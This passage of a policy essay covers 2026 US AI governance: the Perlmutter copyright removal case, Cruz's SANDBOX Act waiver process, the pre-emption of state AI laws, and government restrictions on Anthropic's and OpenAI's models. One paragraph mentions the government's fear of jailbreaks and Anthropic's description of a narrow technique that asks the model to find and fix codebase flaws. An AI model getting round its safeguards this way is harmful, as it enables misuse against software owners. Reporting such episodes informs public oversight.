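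The Supreme Court took eight months to rule on the government's request to suspend Perlmutter's injunction. SCOTUSblog's *Blanche v. Perlmutter* (2025) records that on 26 November the Court put off a decision until it had heard arguments in two other removal cases, and that Justice Clarence Thomas would have sided with the government immediately. Those cases concerned Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission and Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve. The Court decided both on 29 June 2026, writing in Slaughter's case that neither Congress nor the courts may force a president to keep officials he cannot work with. The next day it refused the request in Perlmutter's case, as IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) reported.

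CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* (2026) called the refusal a rare loss for the administration in its efforts to fire officials. The loss was narrow, because the justices say in the second of the order's two sentences, quoted in Hershberger's *Register of Copyrights Can Keep Job While Suit Continues, SCOTUS Says* (2026), that they are not ruling on the merits. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) notes that the order leaves open whether Trump can remove officials at the Library.

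In *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, Blake Reid, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thought the administration had by then lost interest. He noted that the quarrel over AI and fair use had faded from view and that Blanche had since become acting Attorney General. He agreed with another scholar that Perlmutter now had plenty of time to wait the administration out. In October 2026, however, the administration was again urging the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. It argued that the Supreme Court's decision to protect Cook for the time being did not entitle Perlmutter to the same treatment.

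The outcome could affect the training report as well as her job. In May 2025 the Office promised a final version "in the near future", with no substantive changes expected. It had not published one by July 2026, when Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* suggested that Perlmutter's continued tenure might finally allow it to appear. A replacement chosen by the administration could rewrite the report or leave it unfinished.

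## The Cruz waiver bill and the wider deregulation debate

Belanger's third article was about federal regulation in general, not copyright. On 10 September 2025, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025), which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. Belanger's article was published the next day. Its title begins "Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump" and attributes the charge to critics.

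A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product without following certain rules, usually for a limited time and under supervision. Kraus (2026) reports in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, published by the legal site Lawfare, that Britain, Singapore, Utah and Texas already had AI sandboxes running or in preparation. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz's office called the sandbox a policy endorsed by the AI Action Plan. The plan recommended sandboxes but did not propose letting the White House overrule regulators who objected.

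"Bribe" is too strong a word for what the bill contains, since it doesn't provide for payments and bribing a federal official would still be a crime. But a company can gain from a friendly White House without bribing anyone, and whether the bill would make that easier depends on who grants the waivers and on what grounds.

### One application

Suppose a company sells a chatbot-powered talking toy to children under 13. To improve the toy, it wants to keep recordings of the children's voices without first getting their parents' consent. A rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, forbids this.

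The company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It would have to name each rule it wants waived and explain why. It would also have to describe the benefits, the foreseeable risks and how it plans to reduce those risks. It would have to disclose any criminal convictions of the company, its senior managers or its directors, but not political donations. The bill recognizes only three kinds of risk: harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. It defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", so the children's loss of privacy would probably count only if it amounted to an unfair or deceptive practice.

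OSTP would pass the application to the FTC within 14 days. The FTC would then have 90 days to decide and could ask for one 30-day extension. If the FTC missed the deadline, OSTP would presume it had no objection and could go ahead, so an understaffed agency might let a waiver through by doing nothing. To refuse, the FTC would have to explain what harm the waiver could cause, how likely that harm was, and why it could not approve part of the request or a revised version.

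The company could appeal a refusal to OSTP, which would have 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses the concerns" and could then grant the waiver itself. Congress set up the FTC to be independent of the president, whereas OSTP's director works for him. This difference has narrowed since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Rebecca Slaughter's case, because a president who can dismiss FTC commissioners has some influence over their decisions. The bill lists the decisions that people may challenge in court, and OSTP's ruling on an appeal is not clearly among them. The waiver would take effect only after the company signed an agreement with both OSTP and the head of the FTC. The bill does not specify what happens if the head of the FTC refuses to sign.

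Even with the extension and an appeal, the official steps would take about eight months. The waiver would last two years, and the company could request up to four two-year renewals. OSTP would have to grant them unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement without fixing the breach. The toy company could therefore go ten years without following the rule, and the FTC could not fine it for that as long as it kept to the agreement. In return, it would have to tell customers it was in the program, report harmful incidents within 72 hours and file regular reports.

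OSTP could also apply for waivers itself. Kraus points out that if an agency turned it down, OSTP could decide its own appeal. Any company could then apply to use the waiver. Once a year, OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend. Congress could approve the changes by simple majorities, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate.

### Favours and free passes

The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argued that the bill would let the administration "directly pick winners and losers". It said companies whose chief executives donate to Trump would play by different rules from start-ups. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *Advocates Warn Against Ted Cruz's Industry-Friendly 'Sandbox' for AI*, asked who could enter the sandbox and why.

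A start-up could apply on the same terms as a large company, and OSTP could help it fill in the form. But large companies can more easily pay for lawyers through an eight-month process, and they have better access to the White House. The point about donors is a prediction, though a reasonable one. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that some AI developers made sizable donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for regulatory exemptions.

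The bill has some safeguards against this. OSTP would have to publish its criteria for judging risk, after public comment, and give Congress the name and application papers of every company that received a waiver. These measures would do more to expose favouritism afterwards than to prevent it. The objection applies less to waivers that OSTP itself requests, since any company could use them. The Revolving Door Project's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* warns that the White House could exempt AI companies from nearly any federal regulation, and that criticism applies more to these waivers.

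Cruz replied that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass" and that people who build or use AI must still "follow the same laws as everyone else", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He gave copyright as one example, and he was right about it, because fair use is part of a federal statute. Kraus stresses that the bill cannot waive federal statutes, state laws or consumers' existing rights to sue. A waiver under the bill therefore could not have given OpenAI the protection it wanted in March.

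Cruz's reply is less convincing for other rules, because a federal regulation is also binding law. How much the exception for statutes protects people depends on how Congress wrote the statute. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, wants the government to relax the requirement that lenders explain credit denials, since some AI models are hard to interpret. A waiver would achieve little, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give reasons. The children's privacy statute, by contrast, prohibits collecting children's data in ways that violate the FTC's rule, so if OSTP waived the rule, the statute would place few limits on the toy company. Parents cannot sue under that statute, though they might have a claim under state law.

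The bill has made little progress. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker entry, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, shows no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. In December 2025 dozens of public interest groups signed a letter against it, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)*. Another letter, on the website of the screenwriters' union WGA, makes the good point that a decade is far longer than any pilot project needs.

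Cruz's bill has not passed, but the idea of an AI sandbox has spread to other legislation. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reported in August that civil rights, labour and consumer groups wanted the Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from a cryptocurrency bill. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* was still arguing against Cruz's own bill in late September 2026. That bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

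### Overriding the states

Cruz had already tried to protect AI companies from state regulation. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a "patchwork" of rules would be "quite burdensome" and asked for one light-touch federal framework (Fortune, 2025). The next month Cruz promoted a moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. A state could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it gave up regulating AI for ten years (Texas Tribune, 2025). Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, feared that a loophole would also put $42 billion in broadband money at risk. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

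An attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill also failed. On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, notes that the White House had delayed and revised the order after many members of Congress, including Republicans, objected to a leaked draft. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. This one directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and told White House advisers to work with Congress on a law that would override the states. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), thought the states were certain to challenge any concrete steps.

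Both measures fit a policy of serving the AI industry as a whole. A company that sells the same model in 50 states saves money by following one set of rules, whether or not its chief executive knows the president. Business groups outside the industry also wanted uniform rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes the National Association of Manufacturers warning of a 50-state patchwork. Someone who sincerely believed that state laws slow innovation would have supported the same measures, so this does not show that Trump or Cruz acted as a favour to anyone.

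### Washington restricts new models

In the spring of 2026 the administration began to restrain AI companies. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed the company's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120. Officials also began to consider government reviews of new models before release, an idea they had mocked when President Biden pursued it. The Platformer writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

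Trump signed an order on 2 June that set up a voluntary version of such reviews. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days to test a model, but Trump rejected it as a threat to innovation. The Brennan Center reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser until March, dropped his opposition after the White House cut the period to 30 days. A purely pro-industry government would not have created this burden, but the shorter period suggests that people close to the industry still had influence.

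The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards for the general public. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic staff, and the company shut off both models for everyone.

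The government worried that someone could "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence of only one narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. If Anthropic was right, it is hard to see why the government restricted only Anthropic. However, the company was defending its own product, and Fable was more capable than competitors' public models.

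In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Of these episodes, this one looks most like favouritism towards a particular firm, although the government may have meant to punish Anthropic rather than to help OpenAI.

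Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the argument that the export controls were another attempt to hurt a company the administration disliked. The order of events gives this some support, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. But Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. As one of Anthropic's largest investors, Amazon had little to gain from inventing a danger. The government also lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic promised, among other things, to give officials early access to new models for testing.

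OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that the government's security concerns were real. On 26 June, the company limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE (2026), a risk advisory firm, reported that Altman called this "bad news" and that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The government cleared the models for wide release on 8 July. If it had simply wanted to help Anthropic's rivals, it would have had no reason to delay the largest of them. It did treat OpenAI more gently, requesting limits on an unreleased model instead of ordering the withdrawal of one already in use, but OpenAI also cooperated from the start.

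The restrictions on GPT-5.6 therefore fit neither explanation, and the export controls are a mixed case, with a plausible security motive and a target that the administration already resented. Critics of Cruz's bill had worried that officials would decide case by case which companies must follow the rules. In 2026 officials did so, though they used the power to restrict companies, and with fewer safeguards than Cruz had proposed. His bill included published criteria, deadlines and written reasons, while the administration had still not released its review framework when Conner (2026) examined it in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

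People on both the left and the right have called the result effectively a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the June order a de facto approval regime.

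Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a clear and transparent process set by statute. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a similar bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would give the federal government that power and impose a duty of care on AI companies, while overriding state AI laws.
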